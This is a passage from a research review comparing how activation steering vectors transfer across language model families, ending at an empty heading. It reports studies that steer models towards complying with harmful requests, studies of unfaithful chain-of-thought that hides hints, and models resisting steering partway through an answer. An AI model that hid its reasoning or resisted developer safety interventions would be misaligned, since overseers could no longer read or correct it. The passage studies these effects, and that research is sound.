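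At each token, their own method strengthens the document's influence if the model's top probability is higher with the document than without it, and otherwise moves back towards the model's memory. On questions where only memory was right, this raised exact matches to between 15.8% and 33.3%. Where only the document was right, Llama 3 8B rose from 59.5% to 75.0%, while the other three models fell by two to four points. The method uses confidence as a sign of which source is right, which can fail even when the document is reliable. On Natural Questions, where the supplied documents contained the right answers, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

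## Comparisons of steering vectors across model families

A steering vector may fail because the model is hard to steer or because the behaviour is hard to steer in any model, and researchers have found evidence for both. If the behaviour is the cause, engineers can use tests on one model to predict how the next will respond. Otherwise, they need to test every new model.

### Forty behaviours in two models

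Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, argued that the behaviour matters more than the model. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as seeking power, holding a political view or accepting a change of goals. Their two main models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, differ in developer, size, architecture and training data. They searched every layer of each model and found that layer 13 worked best for most behaviours in Llama, and layer 21 in Qwen.

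For each question, the gap is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the average gap at each of seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. With a slope of 2, raising the strength by 1 adds two logits to the gap, which would raise the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour from 50% to 88%.

The two models ranked the 40 datasets in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 means the orders are identical, and about 0 means they are unrelated). Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They later added Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B and found high correlations between every pair of models.

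The agreement was weaker when the prompt changed. Tan and colleagues computed vectors with a neutral prompt, then applied them after instructions that told the model to adopt or reject the behaviour. The correlation between Llama's and Qwen's ranks fell to 0.59, which means that one model's ranks could account for 34% of the variation in the other's, down from 59% with neutral prompts. Qwen was also more sensitive to the change, with a correlation of 0.69 between its steerability before and after, compared with 0.89 for Llama.

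An average slope can hide opposite effects on different questions. If a vector adds 2 logits on 60% of questions and subtracts 1 on the other 40%, the average is +0.8, which looks like a moderate success. Tan and colleagues found that in several datasets the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

The answer format partly explains why steering worked better on some questions than on others. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters "A" and "B" when they computed the vectors, but the models were still easier to steer when the desired answer had a particular letter, such as B for accepting a neutral change of goals. Many behaviours were also easier to steer when the desired answer was "Yes". These format effects explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. A poor choice of layer does not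 seem to be responsible, because a new search on the worst datasets nearly always found the same best layer. Researchers have since looked for geometric signs of unreliable vectors in the activations.

Reliability was less similar across the two models than average steerability was. The amount of variation between questions had a correlation of only 0.47 between the models. Llama's results are therefore a better guide to how steerable a behaviour will be on average in Qwen than to how consistently a vector will work there.

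### Five methods in three models

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, found that the effects of steering depended much more on the model. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 17 datasets covering seven areas of safety. They steered the models in three of these areas, trying to make them comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less and show less bias, and used the remaining datasets to measure side effects.

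Three of their five methods add a direction to the activations. One is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Another, PCA, uses the direction along which contrasting examples vary most. LAT also looks for the direction of greatest variation, but among differences between randomly paired examples, and adds it at several layers. The other two methods, DIM and ACE, remove a direction instead. Where d̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, DIM replaces each activation h with

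h′ = h − (h·d̂)·d̂

ACE does the same but adds back the average amount of d̂ in the negative examples. Neither method has a strength parameter to tune.

Siu and colleagues summarised side effects as entanglement, the typical size of the change in score y over the set D of datasets outside the target area:

entanglement = √[ (1/|D|) · Σ_d (y_d,steered − y_d)² ]

The table gives the improvement in the target divided by entanglement.

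| Target and model | DIM (removes) | ACE (removes) | CAA (adds) | PCA (adds) | LAT (adds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, Gemma | none | 5.96 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Harmful compliance, Llama | 6.50 | 7.72 | 0.87 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| Harmful compliance, Qwen | 4.48 | 9.40 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Less hallucination, Gemma | −0.66 | −0.96 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Less hallucination, Llama | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 0.19 |
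| Less hallucination, Qwen | 0.49 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Less bias, Gemma | 5.22 | 2.00 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| Less bias, Llama | 5.46 | 4.08 | 4.14 | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Less bias, Qwen | 6.76 | 2.09 | −0.05 | 5.18 | 8.70 |

Entanglement cannot be negative, so a negative ratio means that the target itself got worse. CAA reduced bias in Llama but slightly increased it in Gemma and Qwen. PCA reduced hallucination in Llama and Qwen but increased it in Gemma. DIM has no value for Gemma because Siu and colleagues discarded any direction that changed the model's predictions on ordinary requests too much, and no direction in Gemma passed that check.

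A ratio can be high even when the improvement is small, because very small side effects also raise it. LAT, for example, had ratios of 7.05 and 8.70 for bias but produced little change.

Side effects also depended on the model. Steering to reduce hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Steering towards harmful compliance severely worsened Llama's explicit bias and moral judgement but had almost no effect on either in Qwen. In all three models, however, social behaviours such as flattering users or prolonging conversations were among the most affected, while reasoning scores changed little.

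### Unequal doses

Some of the differences in the table probably come from the settings. Siu and colleagues normalised every direction, apparently to length 1, and tried whole-number strengths from −3 to 3 for the methods that add a direction. Bhandari and Wade measured activations about 28 times as long in Qwen2.5-7B as in Llama-3.1-8B. If lengths were similar at the layers Siu and colleagues used, the strongest single addition was 0.32 times as long as the activation in Llama and 0.011 times as long in Qwen. Adding a perpendicular vector of that size would turn the activation by about 18 degrees in Llama and by less than one degree in Qwen.

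*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) provides similar evidence from vectors for 36 writing styles in the same two models. The settings it reports imply an average vector length of about 2 at layer 16 and 4 at layer 20 in Llama, and about 15 and 29 in Qwen. An added vector of length 3 is therefore about as long as a typical style vector in Llama, but only a tenth to a fifth as long as one in Qwen.

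This would explain why CAA appeared to work only in Llama. A very small dose has little effect on the target or on anything else, so the ratio compares two small numbers and its sign may be due to chance. The results for one type of hallucination, false statements unsupported by the prompt or the training data, fit this explanation. CAA and PCA raised Llama's accuracy to one and a half times its baseline, while Gemma and Qwen hardly responded to any method. DIM and ACE, which remove part of the activation and so adjust to its length, produced harmful compliance in every model where Siu and colleagues could apply them.

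Dose does not explain all the differences between models. Both DIM and ACE increased hallucination in Gemma and reduced it in Llama and Qwen. But this may not be a difference between families, because the sign of the effect also changed between sizes of Qwen-2.5. DIM's ratio for hallucination was 1.16 in the 1.5B model, −1.83 in the 3B model and 0.49 in the 7B model. For bias, the ratios were −2.67, 0.53 and 6.76 respectively.

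Tan and colleagues kept each vector at its natural length, which partly corrects for such differences and may be one reason they found more agreement between models. Other researchers choose steering settings separately for each model. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) steered at layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B, 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, and searched for a strength for each concept. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), one method needed less than a twentieth of the strength in Llama-3.2-3B that it needed in that paper's other two models.

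### The same order with different effects

The two positions also concern different questions. A rank correlation shows whether behaviours fall in the same order across models, but does not measure how large the effects are or whether they are positive. The steerabilities in this table are invented.

| Behaviour | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Accepting correction | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
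| Honesty | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.4 | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| Average | 1.15 | 0.30 | 1.15 |

Models A and B have a rank correlation of 1, so a study like Tan and colleagues' would find perfect agreement between them. But every effect is smaller in Model B, where a vector meant to increase refusal reduces it. Models A and C have the same average effect, but the behaviours rank in the opposite order. Only a reversal like this contradicts the claim that the ranking of behaviours is a property of the dataset.

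Siu and colleagues' results show partial agreement by this test. When combinations of method and target are ranked by their ratios, the rankings have a correlation of 0.60 between Gemma and Llama, 0.57 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.48 between Llama and Qwen. Tan and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.59, with changed prompts, but part of the agreement between these three models comes from some methods being better than others in every model. The largest disagreement is CAA on bias, which ranks fourth of 15 in Llama and last in Qwen. The dose in Qwen was probably too small, so this difference is weak evidence against a shared ranking.

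If the order of behaviours is similar across models, it is useful for choosing which behaviours to try first. However, a correlation across models does not give the sign or size of a vector's effect in a particular model, which matter more to someone relying on that vector to increase refusal.

### Style, summaries and decisions to act

Subbiah and colleagues' test of writing styles is a better comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, because they tuned the layer and strength for every style in each model, choosing the setting that expressed the style most strongly while keeping the text coherent. Six styles were among the ten most steerable in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and words in capitals. Six others were among the ten least steerable in both, including rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration. If the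 two rankings were unrelated, the top tens would share fewer than three styles on average.

The exceptions were large, however. Emoji worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, and onomatopoeia worked very well in Llama but not in Qwen. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often wrote normal text without the requested style. Incoherence suggests too much steering and a missing style may mean too little, but a success rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

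When Subbiah and colleagues moved from general questions to emails and summaries, some of the effects were the same in both models. Second-person narration and header structure transferred poorly, while tweet style became much stronger. Some of this may come from the scoring, since they used a different judge for the new tasks.

Steering gave the most consistent results across families when models wrote free-form summaries. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models from Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They used unnormalized difference-of-means vectors and could control topic, sentiment and reading difficulty in all three families. In the 1B Llama model, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.08 without steering, −0.55 at a steering strength of −2 and 0.79 at +2.

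Toxicity was hard to induce in every family. It usually appeared only at steering strengths above 2, where the text broke down into repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. If they are right, models from different families can respond similarly to steering because their developers trained against the same behaviour in similar ways.

Steering also made the text less fluent. When Braun and colleagues steered reading difficulty, a language model judge rated fluency at 0.98 without steering, 0.93 at a strength of 1 and 0.45 at 2. Larger models tolerated strong steering better and were easier to control. That may not hold for other behaviours, since *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work in which larger models were not necessarily more steerable.

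Effects can also agree in direction but differ in size. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) steered models to act more readily, for example by calling a tool, and measured this readiness separately from the ability to tell when to act and when to hold back. In Qwen3-8B, readiness rose on all four additional benchmarks, by 0.54 to 1.11 units. In Mistral-24B, it rose by about 1.95 on two of them, but on the other two every steering strength disturbed the model's ability to tell when to act. Readiness also rose on all four in Qwen3.5-27B, but only one change was statistically significant. The two Qwen models therefore differed in how reliably they responded, even though they come from the same developer.

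These tests all measure whether a vector changes the intended behaviour under fairly normal conditions, whereas *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) evaluates steering methods under conditions closer to deployment.

### Steering models to acknowledge hints

A model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, is unfaithful when it leaves out something that influenced the answer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by steering. They added a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer, and checked whether the model mentioned the hint. They built the steering vectors from reasoning that acknowledged the hint and reasoning that did not. The table shows how steering changed the share of responses that acknowledged the hint.

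| Hint and question set | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, MMLU | near 0 | near 0 | +0.26 |
| Professor, BBH | near 0 | near 0 | +0.10 |
| Professor, GPQA | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Hidden metadata, GPQA | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Hint about the grader, GPQA | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Unethical tip, GPQA | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.18 |

Only Gemma-3 12B improved reliably; the smaller Gemma did not, so model family alone does not predict success. The hints that responded best also differed between models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the unethical tip produced Gemma-3 12B's largest gain and Qwen's worst result. Each GPQA figure has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05, so most of the differences could be due to chance, but the gap of 0.22 between these two models on the unethical tip is less likely to be.

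Even in Gemma-3 12B, the vector had opposite effects on different questions. With the professor's hint on GPQA, steering added an acknowledgement to 22% of responses and removed one from 16%, for a net gain of 6 points. The benefit was clearer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where Gemma-3 12B chose the hinted answer about as often as before but failed to acknowledge the hint in only 5% of those cases, down from 31%.

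Nguyen and colleagues also applied vectors built for one hint or question set to another. A transferred vector's effect was close to that of a vector built for the new setting. Over all three models, the correlation between these two effects was 0.87 across hints and 0.97 across question sets. The transferred vector's effect correlated much less with its effect in its original setting (0.11 across hints and 0.22 across question sets). Some of the agreement between transferred and newly built vectors came from testing both on the same questions. With separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell from 0.87 to 0.41 and from 0.97 to 0.75, though the smaller samples also made these estimates noisier.

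This result refines the claim that steerability is a property of the dataset. Tan and colleagues built and tested each vector on the same behaviour, so they could not tell whether the training examples or the test questions mattered more. When the behaviour was acknowledging hints, the test questions mattered more. A vector that works well on MMLU could therefore work poorly on GPQA, and building a new vector from GPQA examples might not help.

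The failures in the two smaller models could still be due to the experimental settings. Nguyen and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and used the same three strengths, 2.5, 5 and 7.5, in all three models, so the strength relative to each model's activations may have differed widely. Qwen showed a marginal overall gain on GPQA only at 7.5, which suggests that higher strengths are worth trying. Nguyen and colleagues also steered each combination of model, hint and question set at a single layer, chosen by how well a simple classifier could detect acknowledgement there. The layer varied between combinations, so some of the apparent differences between question sets may be due to the choice of layer. A search over layers and relative strengths in each model would show whether the method itself fails in Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B.

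## Measurements inside the models

Searching over layers and strengths in every new model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for activation measurements that predict whether a steering vector will work. Several are good at predicting which behaviours respond to steering within a model, but they are much less useful for explaining why one model family responds better than another.

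### Signal and noise in the examples

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied the examples that go into a vector made by contrastive activation addition. At any one layer, the examples form two clouds of activations, one for answers that show the behaviour and one for answers that do not. The steering vector μ runs from the centre of the second cloud to the centre of the first. Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares its length with the spread of the clouds:

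SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Each term Tr Σ adds up the variances of all the coordinates within one cloud.

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. Answers that show the behaviour give the points (2, 1), (2, −1), (4, 1) and (4, −1), and the other answers give (−2, 1), (−2, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The centres are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), so μ is (4, 0) and its squared length is 16. Each coordinate has a variance of 1 within each group, so the SNR is 16 / (2 + 2) = 4. If the second coordinates were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, their variance would be 9 and the SNR would fall to 16 / (10 + 10) = 0.8, even though μ would be the same.

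Bhattarai and Alhanai computed this ratio at each layer of six instruction-tuned models for 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They built the vectors from half of the questions and measured steerability on the other half. They also measured alignment, the average cosine between μ and the difference within each pair of examples. The first two columns give each measure's correlation with steerability across all combinations of dataset and layer. The last column gives the SNR's rank correlation with steerability after removing differences between datasets, so it shows how well the SNR identifies good layers for a given behaviour.

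| Model | SNR | Alignment | SNR, differences between datasets removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Part of the correlation between SNR and steerability may come from the dose. A longer μ gives a stronger push per unit of strength, and its squared length is also the numerator of the SNR. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this on the personality datasets by correlating the numerator alone with steerability. The full ratio predicted steerability better in every model except Qwen 3 4B, so length is probably not the whole explanation. Repeating the test with vectors of equal relative dose would show how much the dose contributes.

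To find out why the SNR predicts how well steering works, Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations with a known behaviour direction and many irrelevant background features. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between μ and the true direction. It was only weakly related to the number of active background features (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the features overlapped (−0.01). They suggest that steering works to the extent that μ recovers the true direction.

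The simulation makes this result almost inevitable, however. The background features have the same average in both clouds, so only sampling error can turn μ away from the true direction. With n examples in each cloud, the relation is approximately

cos² ≈ 1 − 1 / (n · SNR)

With 400 examples per cloud, as in the simulation, an SNR of 0.005 gives a cosine of about 0.71 and an SNR of 0.05 gives about 0.97. More examples would bring the cosine closer to 1 at the same SNR, so collecting more would fix real vectors if they failed only because of sampling error.

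### When the examples disagree

More examples don't seem to be enough to make steering reliable. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For most behaviours, the vectors built from 150 and 500 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95, so the extra examples barely changed their direction. Yet an earlier paper from the same project, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), found that steering moved about a third of answers in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, in line with what Tan and colleagues had found.

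Both works trace the failures to disagreement among the individual differences that are averaged to make the steering vector. Suppose two pairs of examples give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Each has a length of 3.16, and their average, (3, 0), is nearly as long. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), each is still 3.16 long, but they mostly cancel and their average is only (1, 0). Adding that average moves the activations for either question only a little in the required direction. In Braun's data, the typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

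Separation between the two clouds also predicted success. Braun projected every activation onto the line through the two centres and computed

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √[½ · (variance⁺ + variance⁻)]

In the two-coordinate example, d′ is 4 with either set of second coordinates because it counts only the spread along the steering direction, while the SNR counts spread in every direction. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the clouds overlapped along the steering direction. A higher d′ went with larger effects and fewer answers moving the wrong way.

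Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviours. If becoming more agreeable requires different changes for questions about money and questions about family, no single vector will suit both. Braun also reports that trained classifiers separated the two clouds of activations with little overlap, even for behaviours that steer badly. But Braun scored the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations they had learned from, and each activation has 4,096 coordinates. With so many coordinates, a classifier can usually separate even randomly labelled points. The result therefore needs a test on new examples before it might suggest that the information is present but lies along another line.

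Steering can also be unreliable when the examples agree. Braun compared seven ways of writing the example prompts. Adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour made the differences within pairs much more consistent, and for most behaviours ten pairs were then enough for a stable vector. But steering did not become clearly more reliable, and 29% to 43% of answers, depending on the prompt type, still moved the wrong way. Using the same instruction in every prompt may add a shared difference that has little to do with how the model later answers. The test questions all used the original format, which may have put vectors from the other formats at a disadvantage, but the result still suggests that a prompt format should not be chosen by its alignment score.

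### What the correlations leave out

The correlations in the table compare datasets and layers within each model, so they don't explain differences between families. Suppose steerability is twice the SNR in one model and half the SNR in another. SNR and steerability would correlate perfectly within each model, but at the same SNR the first model would be four times as steerable. Bhattarai and Alhanai also report a correlation of 0.76 over all six models together, but this mixes a few differences between models with many between datasets and layers.

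A measurement that predicts the effect of steering equally well across families may mainly describe the concept, not the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used the logit lens to measure how often each layer ranked the right answer first. Across 24 simple concepts, the score at the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering in five models. Steering had a strong effect on continents, which scored high, and hardly any on whether a number is odd or even, which scored near zero. Scores from Gemma-2-2B also predicted the effect of steering in Qwen 7B (0.85) and Llama 8B (0.88), so an engineer could use a small model to screen concepts for a larger one from another family. But a score from Gemma contains no information about how Qwen differs from Gemma. The test also used only one-token answers, which a vector can favour by raising a single logit.

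Some measurements predict the effect of steering better in one family than in another. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tests steering with directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations down into many features. For each feature, the researchers found the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Crowded features, meaning those with many similar neighbours, usually needed less strength. At layer 20, the rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1-8B it was about −0.2 at both layers tested. In Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted whether a feature could be steered at all, but not how much strength it needed. The Gemma autoencoders were of a different type from the Llama and Qwen ones, so the contrast may come from the autoencoders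 rather than the models.

The ranking of models can depend on how the steering vector is made. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* measured how often steered answers were coherent and showed the intended concept, averaged over a wide range of steering strengths. With difference-of-means vectors, the success rate was 22% in Gemma-2-2B, 19% in Qwen3-1.7B and 16% in Llama-3.2-3B. With directions from a trained classifier, Gemma still ranked first at 23%, but Llama rose to 18% and Qwen fell to 11%. These averages depend on which strengths the researchers included. Activations from the first six tokens predicted fairly well whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong in a single attempt. On new concepts, these predictions scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives the three outcomes equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

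Activation sizes differ much more clearly between families. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) recorded the largest single activation value in each of 24 models. It was in the hundreds or low thousands in Qwen3.5 models and 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. The maximum depended much less on model size than on family, but it also varied by generation, rising from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then falling sharply in Qwen3.5. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's uneven activation lengths come from its additional normalisation steps, which rescale what each component writes to the residual stream. Such differences change the relative dose that a given setting produces, which affects whether the setting transfers between models.

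### The right answer by a different route

Even when a vector works, it may work differently in different models. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether function vectors recreate the activations a model produces when it does a task normally. For each of two models, they chose one combination of task, layer and strength that worked well. The task was changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama.

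Each test began with a prompt whose ten examples had shuffled answers, so that the task was unclear. A matching prompt had the answers in the right order. As a reference, Shih and colleagues copied the final token's activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled one, at the chosen layer and every later layer. This made the model give the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table shows how much of the reference effect each smaller change produced, measured by the log-probability of the right answer minus that of an alternative.

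| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations from the chosen layer onwards (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Correct activation at the chosen layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function vector at its working strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Three other task-related directions of the same length | 0.61 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.09 |
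| Random direction of the same length | 0.18 | −0.32 to 0.09 |

The two ranges for Llama are the same because Shih and colleagues give one range for all four comparison directions. The natural difference is the distance between the correct and shuffled activations at the chosen layer. Its median was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The working vectors had lengths of 211 in Qwen and 20 in Llama, which are 77 and 26 times the median natural difference.

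In Llama, only the vector for the right task had a large effect. In Qwen, three other directions, including a function vector for a different task, had at least as large an effect as the intended vector. A researcher who tested only the intended vector in Qwen would have wrongly credited the effect to its direction. The score is a difference, so a large intervention could also raise it by making the alternative less likely. The two models did different tasks, so this comparison does not show that Qwen models are generally less selective than Llama models.

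Copying the correct activation at one layer probably failed because that layer doesn't contain all the information about the task. In a normal run, later layers can still get information from the examples earlier in the prompt. After a change at one layer, they still get it from the shuffled examples. Task vectors also replace the activation at only one layer, and they worked in many models, but the prompts in those experiments contained no examples that could contradict the task.

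A much larger vector can avoid this problem because it makes up a large part of the input to later layers. It can push them towards Spanish words or past-tense verbs even if the model has not worked out the task from the examples. Two further tests by Shih and colleagues support this account. In the first, they added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. When they subtracted it early, the task-specific effect disappeared, so the layers in between had not turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task. In the second, they changed which label stood for which answer. The models followed the new labels without steering, but the vector's effect did not reverse to match, and part of it remained tied to the original words.

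Other edits do feed into a model's normal computation. Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed one part of the state in the activations without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the changed state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. A function vector also produced the intended next state in 64% of cases in the first version, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that stored the state, so similar outputs can come from quite different changes inside the model.

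Models may also dampen small changes, which would help explain why vectors of natural size did so little. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer by increasing angles and measured the effect near the end of the model. In all six families tested, the effect stayed small until the rotation reached a certain angle, then rose. The models were more sensitive to directions that represented one concept than to mixtures of two. On average, activations had to be rotated about 5% further towards an equal mixture to have the same effect. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that an injected vector shrinks over the following layers, while the residual stream drifts back towards its original direction. Because small changes had little effect in all six families, this dampening does not by itself explain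 why some families are harder to steer.

### Recovery partway through an answer

A model can also return to the original question after steering has changed its text. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, this time writing mostly about probability, while the steering continued.

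The steering strength was set separately for each direction so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance, which makes weaker steering a less likely explanation for the differences between models. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of answers and improved in 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 each improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

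Five models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of family. The two Llama models differ in training as well as size. McKenzie and colleagues also steered the larger one at 41% of its depth and the smaller one at 59%, which left the larger model more layers in which to recover. Gemma 2 has no 70B version to compare with Llama-3.3-70B. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses cases where a model drifted back to the subject without comment. Even in Llama-3.3-70B, about 96% of answers showed no successful restart, so restarting cannot explain why some vectors fail on most questions.

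Reading its own off-topic text can be enough to make a model restart, without it detecting the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues turned steering off and gave the model off-topic text from its steered answers, the model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases. About 95% of those restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering, so continued steering makes correction harder.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it started from ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after its own correction. The correction may give the model clearer text to follow, or it may involve an internal process that opposes the steering. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 autoencoder features associated with the behaviour, and switching them off reduced successful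 restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features did not reduce the rate.

Prompts and training can both change how often models restart. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. Such an instruction might help a model resist an attacker who can alter its activations, but might also weaken a steering vector that a developer added for safety, though McKenzie and colleagues did not test vectors for honesty or refusal. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

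## Does calibration explain the differences?

Overconfidence may also explain the differences between families. Post-training may make models overconfident, and more so in some families than in others. Methods that reweight token probabilities would then change the output of the most overconfident models less, or would do more damage once they were strong enough to have an effect. There is good evidence that post-training causes overconfidence, but much less that overconfidence explains why interventions fail.

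### Overconfidence after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects. They measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.92 has a confidence of about 0.95. A confident error is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95. The table shows each figure before and after post-training. The last column adds the counts for the two question sets, which the paper also lists separately.

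| Model | ECE | Confident errors, main results | Confident errors, separate counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 (14×) | 63 → 1,630 (26×) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 (16×) | 23 → 672 (29×) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 (35×) | 92 → 924 (10×) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 (20×) | 113 → 1,130 (10×) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 (10×) | not given |

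Calibration became much worse in all five models. In the main results, the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 2.6% to 25.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 2.6% to 10.7% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Part of the increase comes from the prompt. Instruction-tuned models normally receive questions inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. When Huang and colleagues removed the template, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B, and from 637 to 108 in Llama-3-8B, an older model than the Llama in the table. These counts are still 4 to 14 times those of the base models, so changes to the weights also contribute to the increase.

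However, the counts don't support the paper's conclusion that the weights account for most of the increase. Without the template, 51% of the increase remained in Mistral, 34% in Qwen and 15% in Llama. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two worked examples, which the bare prompt lacked. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports the general finding, since its instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than base models regardless of the template.

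In models with published intermediate checkpoints, the increase in confident errors builds up during post-training. The Tülu 3 models were trained from Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning on example responses, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, and finally reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning, while answer length hardly changed.

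DPO can cause overconfidence because its training signal never quite stops. For each pair of responses, the loss is −ln σ(β·Δ), where σ is the logistic function, β is a fixed weight and Δ measures how much further the model favours the better response than it did before DPO. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is

−β · σ(−β·Δ)

This is negative for every finite Δ, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, even when the model knows neither answer. But the pressure to widen the gap fades quickly. At β·Δ = 5, it is only about 1% of its value at Δ = 0, so we can't tell from the formula alone how overconfident a real model will become. When Huang and colleagues ran DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes over the data, ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last.

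### No consistent ranking of families

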